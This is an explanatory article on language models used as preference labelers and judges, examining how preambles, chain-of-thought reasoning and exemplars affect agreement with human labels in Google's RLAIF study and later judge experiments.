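# Language models as preference labelers: how preambles, reasoning and examples in the prompt change agreement with human judgements

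## How does a language model label preferences, and how is its agreement with people measured?

A preference labeler is a language model that a developer prompts to choose the better of two responses to the same input. The input might be a question, a conversation to continue, or a long post to summarize. The input and its two responses make up a preference pair, and the label records which response the model chose. Developers collect tens of thousands of these pairs to train new models and to find out which of two existing models people would rather use.

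Researchers collect pairs because quality in open-ended writing is hard to define but fairly easy to recognise. For example, most people can pick the better of two summaries of a stranger's relationship problem, though hardly any could write down a formula for a good one.

### What the labels are for

In training, the labels usually feed a reward model, which is a model that scores responses. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, described the procedure in three steps. They sampled summaries of Reddit posts from several sources and had people choose the better one of each two. Then they trained the reward model, a language model with an extra output layer that turns a post and a summary into a single number. If r_w is the score of the summary that people preferred and r_l the score of the other, training minimises

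$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The further the winner's score pulls ahead, the smaller this loss gets. In the last step they used reinforcement learning to adjust the summarising model until its summaries earned high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they had started with. Without some such penalty, a model can end up writing text that the reward model rates highly and people find poor.

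Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same method as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but a language model provides the preference labels instead of people.

The obvious reason to replace human annotators with a language model is cost. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google, estimates that labelling one pair of summaries costs about $0.06 with OpenAI's GPT-4, even when the model reads every pair twice, and $0.67 with a human annotation service. These figures use September 2023 prices and exclude the cost of training annotators or setting up the labeler, so "over ten times cheaper" is best read as an order of magnitude.

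The second use is evaluation, where a preference labeler is usually called a "judge". To compare two chatbots, a developer asks both the same questions and counts how often the judge prefers one chatbot's answers to the other's.

Both uses are recent. In 2022, Anthropic trained an assistant on a mix of human and model-made preferences in its work on Constitutional AI, which Lee and colleagues credit as the first effort at RLAIF. In 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the first systematic study of language models as stand-ins for human voters, an approach they called "LLM-as-a-judge".

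### The four parts of the prompt

One of the posts in the OpenAI collection makes a good example, because it is short. A 20-year-old man has his first real date tomorrow. He met the girl at a festival a few days ago, they are going to cycle half an hour to the beach, and he is nervous. What should he bring, and what should they do? Two of OpenAI's models summarised the post:

- Summary 1 has him going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago, and asking what to bring and what to do.
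- Summary 2 has him going on his first ever date, cycling to the beach, asking for tips, and feeling nervous and excited.

To get a label for this pair, Lee and colleagues would build a prompt from up to four pieces of text.

The prompt begins with a preamble. Their short version tells the model that it is an expert summary rater and should "output 1 or 2 to indicate which summary is better". Their long version starts by defining coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, in wording nearly identical to the instructions OpenAI gave its human labelers for scoring summaries.

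Exemplars can follow the preamble. An exemplar is a worked example containing another post, two summaries of it, and the correct label, sometimes with a written rationale. Lee and colleagues used one about a friendship that broke up after four years, with the label 1. A prompt with no exemplars is zero-shot, one with a handful is few-shot, and one with dozens or more is many-shot.

The pair comes next, in this case the beach post followed by Summary 1 and Summary 2. Labelers tend to favour a response because of where it appears (position bias), so Lee and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

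The last part of the prompt is the ending, which for summaries is "Preferred Summary=". A language model continues the text it receives, and the natural continuation of that string is a digit. To have the model reason before it answers, the developer replaces this ending with a request for a rationale. The developer's software then appends the rationale and the usual ending to the original prompt and runs the model again to get the label.

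The preamble can also reverse the meaning of the label. For conversations about dangerous subjects, Lee and colleagues asked the model which of two responses was *more harmful*. The "preferred" response is then the one that training should discourage, so the researchers have to flip the label afterwards.

### From log-probabilities to a soft label

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Software usually reports the natural logarithm of this probability, called the log-probability. Lee and colleagues used only the log-probabilities of "1" and "2" as the first token after the prompt.

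Suppose that for the beach post the log-probability of "1" is −1.61 and that of "2" is −0.51. (The post and the summaries are real; these numbers are invented.) Undoing the logarithms gives probabilities of about 0.20 and 0.60. The missing 0.20 belongs to other tokens, such as a line break or the word "Summary". The softmax function rescales the two numbers so that they add up to 1:

$$P(\text{``2''}) = \frac{e^{-0.51}}{e^{-1.61} + e^{-0.51}} = \frac{0.60}{0.80} = 0.75$$

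The result is a soft label of 0.25 for Summary 1 and 0.75 for Summary 2.

The soft label depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities, here 1.10. If both were lower by 3, the soft label would be the same, but the model would be giving about 4% of its probability to the two permitted answers and 96% to something else. That would be a sign of a broken prompt, and it can't be detected from the soft label alone, so the raw log-probabilities are worth checking at least once.

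The advantage over a plain "2" shows up in training. Lee and colleagues trained their reward models to match the soft label. For the beach post the loss becomes

$$-0.25 \log \sigma(r_1 - r_2) - 0.75 \log \sigma(r_2 - r_1)$$

and it is lowest when the score of Summary 2 is ahead by 1.10, the same gap as between the log-probabilities. With a hard label the loss goes on shrinking however far apart the scores move, so training pushes as hard on a close call as on an obvious one. A soft label tells the reward model by how much to prefer the winner.

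The 0.75 is the probability that this model, given this prompt, writes "2", and the procedure does not guarantee that three in four people would choose Summary 2.

### Reading the choice from generated text

Some model interfaces return only text, not log-probabilities, so the developer has to let the model write out its answer and then find the choice in it.

Zheng and colleagues, for example, ask the model for a short explanation and then a verdict, written as the letter A, B or C inside double square brackets, with C for a tie. A few lines of code can extract the verdict if the model keeps to this format. GPT-4 always did in their tests, but Vicuna-13B, a much smaller model that the same group had trained, broke the format in 22.5% to 78.8% of cases, depending on the prompt. It often did so by writing an ordinary sentence saying that answer A was better than answer B, which a person can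 easily understand but the code had trouble reading.

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, treat this as a general weakness of matching rules, since small variations in phrasing can cause unnoticed errors. The remedies they list include specifying in the prompt how the last sentence must begin, showing the format in exemplars, and using constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format. Constrained decoding can, however, distort the model's probabilities and make the output worse. They also report that log-probability scores depend heavily on the prompt's exact wording and on how the model splits text into tokens.

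Reading the text also yields only a single choice, which loses the probability of 0.75. A developer can estimate it roughly by sampling the answer many times. If 15 of 20 samples are "2", the estimate is 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.10, but this takes 20 runs instead of the one needed with log-probabilities.

### Counting agreement

Whichever way the label comes out, the usual test is to compare it with a label from a person. Lee and colleagues call their measure "AI labeler alignment"; agreement is the plainer word. They round each soft label to a choice, give 1 point if it matches the human choice and 0 if it does not, and take the average:

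$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{labeler's choice}_i = \text{human's choice}_i\big]$$

D is the number of pairs, and 𝟙 is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Here are five invented pairs, with the beach post as the first.

| Pair | Soft label (response 1, response 2) | Labeler's choice | Human's choice | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25, 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
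| 2 | 0.60, 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.97, 0.03 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.45, 0.55 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.51, 0.49 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The labeler matched the human on three of the five pairs, so its agreement is 60%. Its soft label was close to certain on pair 3 and close to even on pair 5, but both count equally as mismatches. Rounding discards the strength of preference recorded in the soft label, so two labelers with equal agreement can still produce quite different training data.

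Random guessing between two responses would agree with the human about 50% of the time. Always answering "1" would do about as well if the order of the responses is random. An agreement of 60% is therefore poor, only ten points better than guessing. Agreement far below 50% is nearly always caused by a mistake in the set-up. For example, if someone forgets to flip the labels from a prompt that asks which response is "more harmful", a true agreement of 70% is reported as 30%.

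Some studies allow ties, which lowers the agreement expected by chance. Zheng and colleagues measured GPT-4's agreement with human experts both ways, on the same questions from the first round of their benchmark. With ties as a third option, GPT-4 matched the experts on 66% of 1,343 votes, where chance is 33%. Without ties, it matched them on 85% of 859 votes, where chance is 50%. Part of the increase comes from the higher chance rate, and part probably comes from dropping the tied pairs, since a tie tends to mean that the two answers were hard to tell apart. Comparing percentages across papers therefore requires checking how each one handled ties.

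### Whose labels the labeler has to match

An agreement figure also depends on who did the labelling, and under what instructions. Four collections account for much of the evidence on prompts.

Stiennon and colleagues collected OpenAI's summary comparisons. They hired labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling firms, Scale and Lionbridge, gave them paid training, and kept those who were fast enough and agreed often enough with the researchers. The labelers followed written criteria and marked on a 9-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Most pairs went to a single labeler, so the "human choice" is usually one person's opinion, and a second person would often have chosen differently. Stiennon and colleagues report 64,832 comparisons in the public release, while Lee and colleagues report 92,000.

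The workers who labelled Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues had much more freedom. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) recruited crowdworkers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and from Upwork, who chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. For the helpful set, they picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmless set, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which explains the odd preamble that Lee and colleagues used. The base sets hold 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Bai and colleagues largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and selected them by the quality of their writing, without filtering for agreement. They did drop every comparison in which the worker expressed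 only the weakest available preference. These dialogues therefore have no rubric comparable to OpenAI's for summaries, which a prompt writer can copy into a preamble.

MT-Bench is smaller and was built for evaluation. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that include writing, mathematics and coding. They collected answers from six models. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes after reading instructions similar to the judge's prompt. The paper counts these voters as experts.

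The Allen Institute for AI published RewardBench in 2024 as a test for reward models. Many of its labels follow from how its makers built the pairs. For example, one piece of code is correct and the other contains a bug, or one reply refuses a dangerous request and the other complies. A score on those pairs is closer to an exam score than to a measure of agreement with somebody's taste.

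## What did Google's study of preambles, reasoning and examples find?

In one experiment, Lee and colleagues tested the prompt's preamble, its request for a rationale, and its number of exemplars. They posted the study to the preprint server arXiv in September 2023 and published an expanded version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. Their labeler came from PaLM 2, a family of Google language models from 2023. Newer models have since overtaken PaLM 2, so the percentages are out of date, but the pattern is still of interest, mainly because each task had a different best prompt.

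### The design

The main experiment used PaLM 2 Large, the largest of the three model sizes in the study, for every prompt. The model had been trained to follow instructions, but not with reinforcement learning. It labelled pairs for three tasks: OpenAI's Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpful dialogues and Anthropic's harmless dialogues.

To keep the runs short, Lee and colleagues randomly sampled 15% of the training pairs for summaries and 10% for each kind of dialogue. For summaries only, they then kept the pairs where the human annotator had been confident, meaning a rating of 1, 2, 8 or 9 on OpenAI's 9-point scale. This left 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task.

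The filter removes the hard-to-judge pairs, where a labeler is most likely to disagree with the annotator, so agreement on summaries looks higher than it would on the whole collection. PaLM 2's scores of 78% on summaries and 69% on helpfulness therefore don't show that it judged summaries better than dialogues. Comparing two prompts on the same task is still fair, because both were tested on the same pairs.

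The preamble was either short ("base") or long ("detailed"). The two probably differ less for the dialogues than for the summaries, because the base preambles for dialogues already name the quality to look for. They ask for the "most helpful and honest response" in one task and the most harmful response in the other. The paper prints the detailed preamble for summaries but not the ones for dialogues, so readers can't check how much those added.

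The prompts contained zero, one or two examples, and an extra run on summaries used eight. Google's researchers picked the examples by hand to cover a range of topics. One of the two harmlessness examples shows a person asking how to embezzle money, and the other shows a person asking how to put ransomware on someone's PC. Each has a label that marks the more harmful reply.

When a prompt asks for reasoning, adding an exemplar both shows the model a solved case and sets the format of its reasoning. In the summary prompt with one exemplar, the worked example scores each summary on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and explains each score in a sentence. PaLM 2 then follows the same format. Without exemplars, it wrote its rationale in no set format.

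PaLM 2 judged every pair in both orders, so a single number in the results required about 7,000 runs for 3,500 pairs, or 14,000 if the model had to write a rationale first.

### The results

The figures show agreement with the human annotators, in per cent.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no exemplars | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Base, 1 exemplar | 76.0 | 67.1 | 71.7 |
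| Base, 2 exemplars | 75.7 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Base + reasoning, no exemplars | 77.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Detailed, no exemplars | 77.4 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Detailed, 1 exemplar | 76.2 | 67.6 | 71.5 |
| Detailed, 2 exemplars | 76.3 | 67.3 | 71.6 |
| Detailed, 8 exemplars | 69.8 | – | – |
| Detailed + reasoning, no exemplars | 78.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Detailed + reasoning, 1 exemplar | 77.4 | 67.4 | 69.9 |
| Detailed + reasoning, 2 exemplars | 76.8 | 67.4 | 69.2 |

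Most neighbouring rows differ by less than one percentage point, which is 30 to 40 pairs in samples of this size.

On summaries, the detailed preamble alone raises agreement from 76.1% to 77.4%, and the request for reasoning alone raises it to 77.5%. Using both raises it to 78.0%, the best result for the task, but this gain is smaller than the two separate gains combined. Perhaps a model that reasons about a summary already considers accuracy and coverage without being given definitions of them, but the experiment can't confirm this.

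Agreement on helpfulness hardly changed with the prompt. Only one of the nine alternatives, the base preamble with reasoning, beat the base prompt, at 69.1% against 67.8%. The detailed preamble with reasoning only matched the base prompt.

On harmlessness, adding one exemplar to the base preamble raised agreement from 69.4% to 71.7%, and adding a second raised it to 72.1%, the best result for the task. The exemplars may have helped by showing the model that in this task, unlike the others, the "preferred" response is the worse one.

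The best prompt for one task lost some or all of its advantage on another. The base preamble with two examples ranked first on harmlessness, last on helpfulness, and second to last on summaries.

The only large drop came from the prompt with eight exemplars, which scored 69.8% on summaries, 7.6 points below the same preamble with no exemplars. Truncation did not cause the drop, because Lee and colleagues checked that all the prompts fitted into the model's input. But they tested eight exemplars on only one task, with one preamble and no reasoning, so the result is weak evidence for a general rule about long prompts.

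In the grid, reasoning and exemplars appear together only with the detailed preamble, never with the base preamble, so the experiment also can't fully separate the effects of preamble, reasoning and exemplars.

### Does reasoning "consistently" improve agreement?

The published paper's introduction says that chain-of-thought "consistently improves" agreement with people, and Lee and colleagues' conference slides repeat the phrase, but the results section says "generally improves". The two wordings can be checked against four pairs of prompts in the grid that differ only in the use of reasoning. For each pair, the next table gives the score with reasoning minus the score without it, in percentage points.

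| Rest of the prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no exemplars | +1.4 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| Detailed, no exemplars | +0.6 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Detailed, 1 exemplar | +1.2 | −0.2 | −1.6 |
| Detailed, 2 exemplars | +0.5 | +0.1 | −2.4 |

"Consistently" is accurate for summaries, where reasoning raised agreement in all four comparisons. On helpfulness, only the first difference is big enough to be interesting. On harmlessness, reasoning helped once, made no difference once and hurt twice. When the prompt had detailed instructions and two examples, adding reasoning lowered PaLM 2's agreement from 71.6% to 69.2%, slightly below the 69.4% it reached with the base prompt, which was just a short question.

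The largest gain in each column is in the first row, where the rest of the prompt contained the least. Lee and colleagues noticed this for the dialogues, and later in the paper they write that reasoning helps on those tasks only with the base preamble. Apart from two tiny gains on helpfulness, their figures fit this claim, which is much narrower than the one in the introduction. Readers who see only the first two pages, or only the slides, will get the wrong advice for harmlessness.

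### Other claims that don't match the figures

Lee and colleagues report that the best prompts beat the base prompt by 1.9 points for summaries, 1.3 for helpfulness and 1.7 for harmlessness. The first two figures match the paper's results table, but the third is most likely a typing error. In the table, the best harmlessness prompt scored 72.1% and the base prompt 69.4%, a gain of 2.7 points, and no other prompt scored 1.7 points above the base. The appendix supports the table, since the researchers chose that best prompt, the base preamble with two exemplars, to label the harmlessness data for their training runs. With the corrected figure, the choice of prompt brought the largest gain on harmlessness, and that gain came from exemplars, which the paper otherwise describes as mostly unhelpful.

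On summaries and helpfulness, no prompt with exemplars agreed with human judgements more often than the matching prompt without them. The paper slightly overstates this pattern when it says that agreement "monotonically decreases" as exemplars are added, which means that every addition lowers it. Agreement on summaries rose from 76.2% to 76.3% between one and two exemplars with the detailed preamble, and agreement on helpfulness twice stayed level. These exceptions amount to a handful of pairs.

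On harmlessness, the task where the paper reports a benefit from examples, they helped only when the model answered directly. When it reasoned first, agreement with human judgements fell from 70.1% with no examples to 69.9% with one and 69.2% with two.

The results also support the paper's claim that detailed preambles consistently improve agreement on summaries. Agreement was higher with the detailed preamble in all four matched comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.3 points.

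### The size of the model mattered more than the prompt

Lee and colleagues also had smaller versions of PaLM 2 label the summaries. PaLM 2 Extra Small agreed with the annotators on 62.7% of pairs, PaLM 2 Small on 73.8% and PaLM 2 Large on 78.0%.

Agreement with human judgements was 15.3 points higher for the largest model than for the smallest, about eight times the 1.9 points the largest model gained from switching from the base prompt to the best one. Guessing would score 50%. The largest model scored 28.0 points above that with the best prompt and 26.1 with the base prompt, while the smallest model scored 12.7 points above it.

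PaLM 2 Large also beat PaLM 2 Small with ten of the eleven prompts, including the plainest, and a good prompt would not have made up for choosing the smaller model. But with the eight-example prompt, the larger model scored 69.8%, four points below the smaller one.

The comparison is a little unfair to the small models. Lee and colleagues apparently gave all three sizes the prompt that had worked best for PaLM 2 Large, which asks for a rationale, and a weak model may write rationales that mislead it. A prompt chosen for PaLM 2 Extra Small might have closed some of the gap. They suggest that smaller models' stronger position bias also contributes. Neither the prompt nor position bias seems likely to account for most of the 15-point gap, but confirming this would require running all the prompts on all three models.

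A larger labeler costs more to run, but Lee and colleagues point out that this cost arises only once, before the much smaller reward model replaces the labeler. They conclude that labelers even larger than PaLM 2 Large could be affordable.

### How the advice changed between versions

The first version of the study, from September 2023, covered only summaries. In it, Lee and colleagues recommended combining detailed instructions with chain-of-thought reasoning. That combination is still the best of the eleven for summaries in the published results. At the time, they called the detailed preamble the "OpenAI" preamble, after the source of its wording.

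Two dialogue tasks were added to the study later, and their results weakened the case for detailed preambles and exemplars, which the published introduction describes as "only beneficial for certain tasks". The published version still endorses chain-of-thought reasoning in general, although the dialogue results weaken the case for it in much the same way.

The first version of the paper had not yet covered helpfulness and harmlessness, and the prompt it recommended brings little or no improvement on those tasks. That prompt scores 67.8% on helpfulness, no better than the base prompt. On harmlessness it scores 70.1%, which is 0.7 points above the base prompt and 2.0 points below the best one. It also requires a longer preamble and a written rationale for every pair.

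The change can also confuse people who follow citations. Both versions share an arXiv entry, so "Lee et al., 2023" may mean the early advice or the revised advice. An author who cites the study to show that detailed instructions help in general relies on a claim that the group has since narrowed.

### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No known study has repeated the whole grid on models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers still use the same kind of prompt, and even the same data, but usually with a single wording. *RLTHF* (2025), a method for deciding which pairs people should still label by hand, builds its prompt from a task description, a list of criteria, optional examples and the pair. It applies this prompt to the same Reddit summaries and Anthropic dialogues, using models such as GPT-4o. Its appendix describes the prompts as "not carefully tuned". *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) compares labels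 from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with human labels, also using one prompt.

Two studies come closer, although in both the model grades one response at a time instead of choosing between two. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B score responses from 1 to 5 and measured how closely the scores correlated with human ones (1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). The full prompt described what each score means and included a reference answer. With both the descriptions and the reference answer, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.664 when it scored directly and 0.666 when it reasoned first. With both removed, it was 0.422 without reasoning and 0.487 with it.

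The PaLM 2 results showed the same pattern, with reasoning helping most when the prompt contained little other guidance. Finding it again with a different model, task and measure makes it more believable than either experiment would alone. Yamauchi and colleagues did not vary exemplars, so their results can't show whether reasoning and exemplars still interfere with each other.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) is the most recent study and covers the broadest range of models. It tested ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. The models rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity, and judged whether 600 answers to hard exam questions were correct, given the correct answers. The prompts came in three lengths. The longer ones added both instructions and examples, and the longest also included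 a step-by-step procedure, so the study measures only the combined effect of these additions.

The effect again depended on the task. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On sentiment, alpha was 0.963 or 0.964 with every prompt, so there was little room to improve. On toxicity, where people disagree more with each other, the longest prompt raised alpha from 0.910 to 0.941.

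On the exam answers, a more detailed prompt rarely changed how often the models were right, but it did change the kind of mistake they made. With detailed prompts, the share of errors that came from accepting a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points. The agreement figures for PaLM 2 could miss similar shifts, since a model can agree with people on 70% of pairs under each of two prompts but disagree with them about different pairs. The average accuracy of 96.5% in this task also calls for some caution, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth wherever at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed, which happened for 553 of the 600 items.

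The choice of model explained more of the variation than any other choice in both tasks, much as model size had mattered more than the prompt in 2023. The old grid is hard to rerun on the ten models because, unlike PaLM 2, they reason before answering whether or not the prompt asks them to. The nearest substitute is the setting that controls how much they reason. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared low with medium effort on the exam answers and found no effect on accuracy or on the kind of error. However, a model on low effort still does some reasoning, so they did not test answers given without any, as was possible with PaLM 2.

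## Does a more detailed preamble raise agreement?

Lee and colleagues found that replacing the short preamble with the long one raised agreement slightly on summaries, by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points, but on the two dialogue tasks it helped with some prompts and hurt with others. Experiments with newer models also give mixed results, and they suggest that extra detail can change which mistakes a model makes even when the number of mistakes stays about the same.

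### The two preambles for summaries

The short preamble is 27 words long and gives no hint of what makes one summary "better" than another.

The long one has about 350 words. A post and its two summaries come to 304 words on average, so the model reads more instructions than material. The preamble starts with a general definition: a good summary is shorter than the original, keeps its essence and serves the same purpose. Then it defines four "axes" of quality:

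- Coherence: a reader can easily understand the summary on its own. Being understandable counts for more than being free of grammar mistakes.
- Accuracy: the summary adds nothing that isn't in the post, doesn't mix up people and doesn't mislead.
- Coverage: the summary includes the main facts that a reader needs to understand the situation. It should also match the purpose of the post, for example asking for advice.
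- Overall quality: the summary represents the post well. This axis can take in the other three, as well as "others you feel are important".

The preamble ends by asking which summary "best adheres to" the four axes.

A more detailed preamble could change how a model judges the summaries of the beach post. Summary 1 leaves out that this is the man's first date and that he is nervous. A model with the short preamble might not penalize the omission, since Summary 1 does contain the question he wants answered. Under the definition of coverage, the omission is a flaw because someone who read only Summary 1 would miss much of the situation.

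The definitions don't settle the hard cases, though, because the axes have no weights. The model has to decide whether a full summary with one small error is better than a thin summary with none. The fourth axis also lets the model add whatever it judges important, which is roughly what the short preamble did.

### What detail can do

A written set of criteria like this is called a rubric. Some rubrics only name the qualities that matter, while others also describe what each score looks like, give rules for difficult cases or set out a procedure. "More detail" can mean any of these additions, and they don't all work in the same way.

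A more detailed preamble helps most obviously by giving the model information it lacks. For example, a model can't tell from a Reddit post that OpenAI wanted summaries to preserve a request for advice. The effect can be large when the missing information is important. In the experiment by Yamauchi and colleagues, GPT-4o's scores tracked human scores much better when the prompt contained a reference answer and a description of each score.

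A rubric can also give the model the same instructions that the annotators had. The long preamble for summaries does this, including details such as the tolerance for bad grammar, but there were no official instructions to copy for the dialogues.

This may explain why the long preamble helped only with summaries. Lee and colleagues guess instead that judging a summary is a more complex task, while helpfulness and harmlessness are easier to grasp and so need less explanation. Their data fit both explanations, as well as a third, that the short dialogue preambles already named the quality to look for and so left less to add. Testing a summary rubric of the same length, written by someone who had never seen OpenAI's instructions, could separate the first two. If agreement rose just as much, the match with the annotators' text would not be the reason for the gain.

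Finally, a rubric can make a model stricter or more lenient. For example, if a model grades exam answers and the prompt adds the rule that one missing part makes the whole answer wrong, the model will pass fewer answers. Its agreement with people could rise or fall, depending on whether it had been too generous or too harsh before.

A more detailed preamble can also lower agreement, because the prompt writer may include criteria that the annotators didn't use. If the preamble favors short replies and the crowdworkers preferred long ones, a model that follows its instructions will agree with the crowdworkers less. The risk is greatest for collections like Anthropic's dialogues, where the prompt writer has to guess which criteria the workers used.

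Long rubrics also give the model more to weigh. With a dozen criteria, it may prefer a summary for several minor strengths despite a flaw that a person might treat as decisive.

### Ten recent models and three lengths of prompt

In their ten-model study, Vaugrante and Hagendorff looked more closely at what longer prompts change. They tested each model with three prompt lengths. For the sentiment and toxicity ratings, they also used four numerical scales, which made 120 combinations for each quality. For the exam answers, they varied the reasoning effort instead of the scale, at two levels, which made 60.

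The shortest sentiment prompt contains a question about whether a sentence is positive or negative and explains the two ends and the middle of the scale. The longest rating prompts describe every point on the scale and include scoring principles.

The longer prompts also contain examples, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff took from sentences their human raters had largely agreed on. Any improvement may therefore come partly from the few human ratings in these examples, not only from the better instructions.

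On sentiment, where agreement was close to perfect with every prompt, the average error per sentence fell only from 0.39 to 0.36 points on a 7-point scale.

Longer prompts did raise agreement on toxicity, where the average error fell from 0.68 to 0.50 points. This is the study's best evidence for detailed prompts, but much of the improvement comes from one badly chosen scale. That scale, one of four, ran from −3 to 3, with −3 meaning completely harmless. However, a model may treat 0 as the score for a sentence with nothing wrong with it. On the scale the human raters used, that 0 converts to a 4, which meant "moderately toxic". Models using the −3 to 3 scale rated sentences 0.31 points too toxic on average. The longest prompts removed much of the confusion by explaining each value.

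The benefit is smaller without that scale. The longest prompts reduced the models' average bias (their tendency to rate too high or too low overall) from 0.21 to 0.12 points across all four scales, but only from 0.14 to 0.11 across the other three.

Some of the gain probably remains without the troublesome scale, since changing the length of the prompt shifted the average error on single sentences by 0.12 points with that scale and by 0.10 without it. But when a detailed prompt beats a short one, a developer should check whether the short one did worse only because something in it was confusing. If so, fixing that line may help as much as adding detail.

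### Stricter verdicts on exam answers

Longer prompts barely changed accuracy on the exam answers but reduced leniency, the share of a judge's errors that come from accepting a wrong response. Leniency fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest.

Judging by the error counts, the longest prompt did not stop the models from accepting wrong answers. The last two columns here are calculated from the published totals and shares.

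| Prompt | Accuracy | Errors in 12,000 verdicts | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short ("base") | 96.6% | 406 | 330 | 76 |
| Middle | 96.8% | 386 | 283 | 103 |
| Long | 96.0% | 475 | 249 | 226 |

With the longest prompt, the models accepted about a quarter fewer wrong responses but rejected three times as many correct ones. These extra rejections of correct responses account for most of the fall in leniency. The models did not become better at distinguishing correct responses from wrong ones, though a developer who mainly wants to avoid false approvals might still prefer the longest prompt.

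A likely reason is that the longest prompt changes what counts as a correct response, as well as explaining the task. It tells the model to check both the reasoning and the final answer, and to treat the whole response as false if it contains one critical error, even if the answer looks plausible. A response that reaches the right number by a faulty argument fails this test, but a model could reasonably pass it if the prompt only asks whether the response is correct.

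This also affects how far to trust the accuracy figures, because for most questions the majority verdict counted as the truth. If a few models with the longest prompt spotted a real flaw that the others missed, the study would count them as wrong. On the 124 questions where the set-ups nearly all agreed, accuracy fell from 98.1% with the shortest prompt to 93.6% with the longest. On the 47 disputed questions, which people resolved by hand, it rose from 61.8% to 66.3%, though the effect of prompt length on those questions was not statistically significant. The longest prompt may therefore be somewhat better than its overall score suggests.

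The effect of a longer prompt also varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Terra made 31 errors with the shortest prompt and 78 with the longest, and DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 23 to 76. Both became much stricter. The other eight models together made slightly fewer errors with the longest prompt (321) than with the shortest (352). Gemini 3.7 Flash barely changed, and with every prompt around 97% of its errors were wrong responses that it accepted. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that it favours answers from its own model family, because another Gemini model wrote the responses.

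### The prompt against the choice of model

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's conclusion that the choice of model matters most holds clearly for accuracy in the exam task. Switching models changed accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on average, compared with 0.4 for switching prompts and 0.1 for changing the reasoning effort. The difference between the effects of model and prompt was proportionally smaller for leniency, at 23.2 points for the model and 18.1 for the prompt. Reasoning effort again had the least effect, at 2.3 points.

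The conclusion needs qualifying for toxicity, where changing the scale shifted the average bias by 0.19 points, more than changing the model or the prompt (0.15 each). The model had the largest effect only after the −3 to 3 scale was removed, and then by a small margin, with 0.15 points against 0.13 for the prompt.

No model was best throughout, either. Depending on the prompt and scale, five models ranked first on sentiment and six on toxicity. GLM-5.3 came first in four of the twelve toxicity set-ups and ninth in two others. A developer who chooses a model using one prompt and then rewrites the prompt may therefore need a different model.

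### How much of this carries over to pairs

None of these tasks involved choosing between two responses, which matters most for the finding on strictness. A model that grades one answer at a time needs a threshold between pass and fail. A preference labeler that must output 1 or 2 needs no such threshold, so its label stays the same if a detailed preamble makes it equally harsher towards both responses.

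The preamble changes the label only if it penalizes one response more than the other. For example, a rule that any factual error disqualifies a summary would penalize a lively but slightly wrong summary more than a dull but accurate one. When the labeler compares pairs, the relative weights of the criteria therefore matter more than their overall strictness, but the long summary preamble doesn't specify those weights. Strictness also matters when the labeler may declare a tie, because the model needs a threshold for how large a difference must be to count.

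Older work is also divided. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite two 2024 studies in their literature review. Wei and colleagues studied judges and prompt templates in alignment tasks and found that the choice of prompt and of model substantially affects how robust a judge is. Thakur and colleagues found that long or complex prompts made judges less accurate. Newer models have since replaced those tested in both studies, so the finding about long prompts may not apply to a model that can take a whole book as input.

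### Preambles fitted to human labels

People wrote all the preambles so far based on their own ideas of good instructions. A developer who already has some human labels can use those labels to write the preamble.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, did this for five kinds of text, including short stories, student essays and chatbot replies. Most of the datasets they used record only a score for each text, without the annotator's explanation, so they tried to reconstruct the missing explanations.

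A reasoning model, either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b, read the original guidelines and rated each text 16 times, writing out its reasoning each time. Zhang and colleagues kept only the first attempt whose score matched the human annotator's. The idea is that reasoning that reaches the annotator's score is more likely to resemble the annotator's own.

They then used the surviving explanations to rewrite the guidelines. A language model read ten explanations for each score and condensed them into step-by-step instructions. For the rubric, it extracted short criticisms, such as a complaint about an incoherent plot, from 50 explanations per score. Software grouped similar criticisms and picked the most typical ones, which the model used to write a new description of each score.

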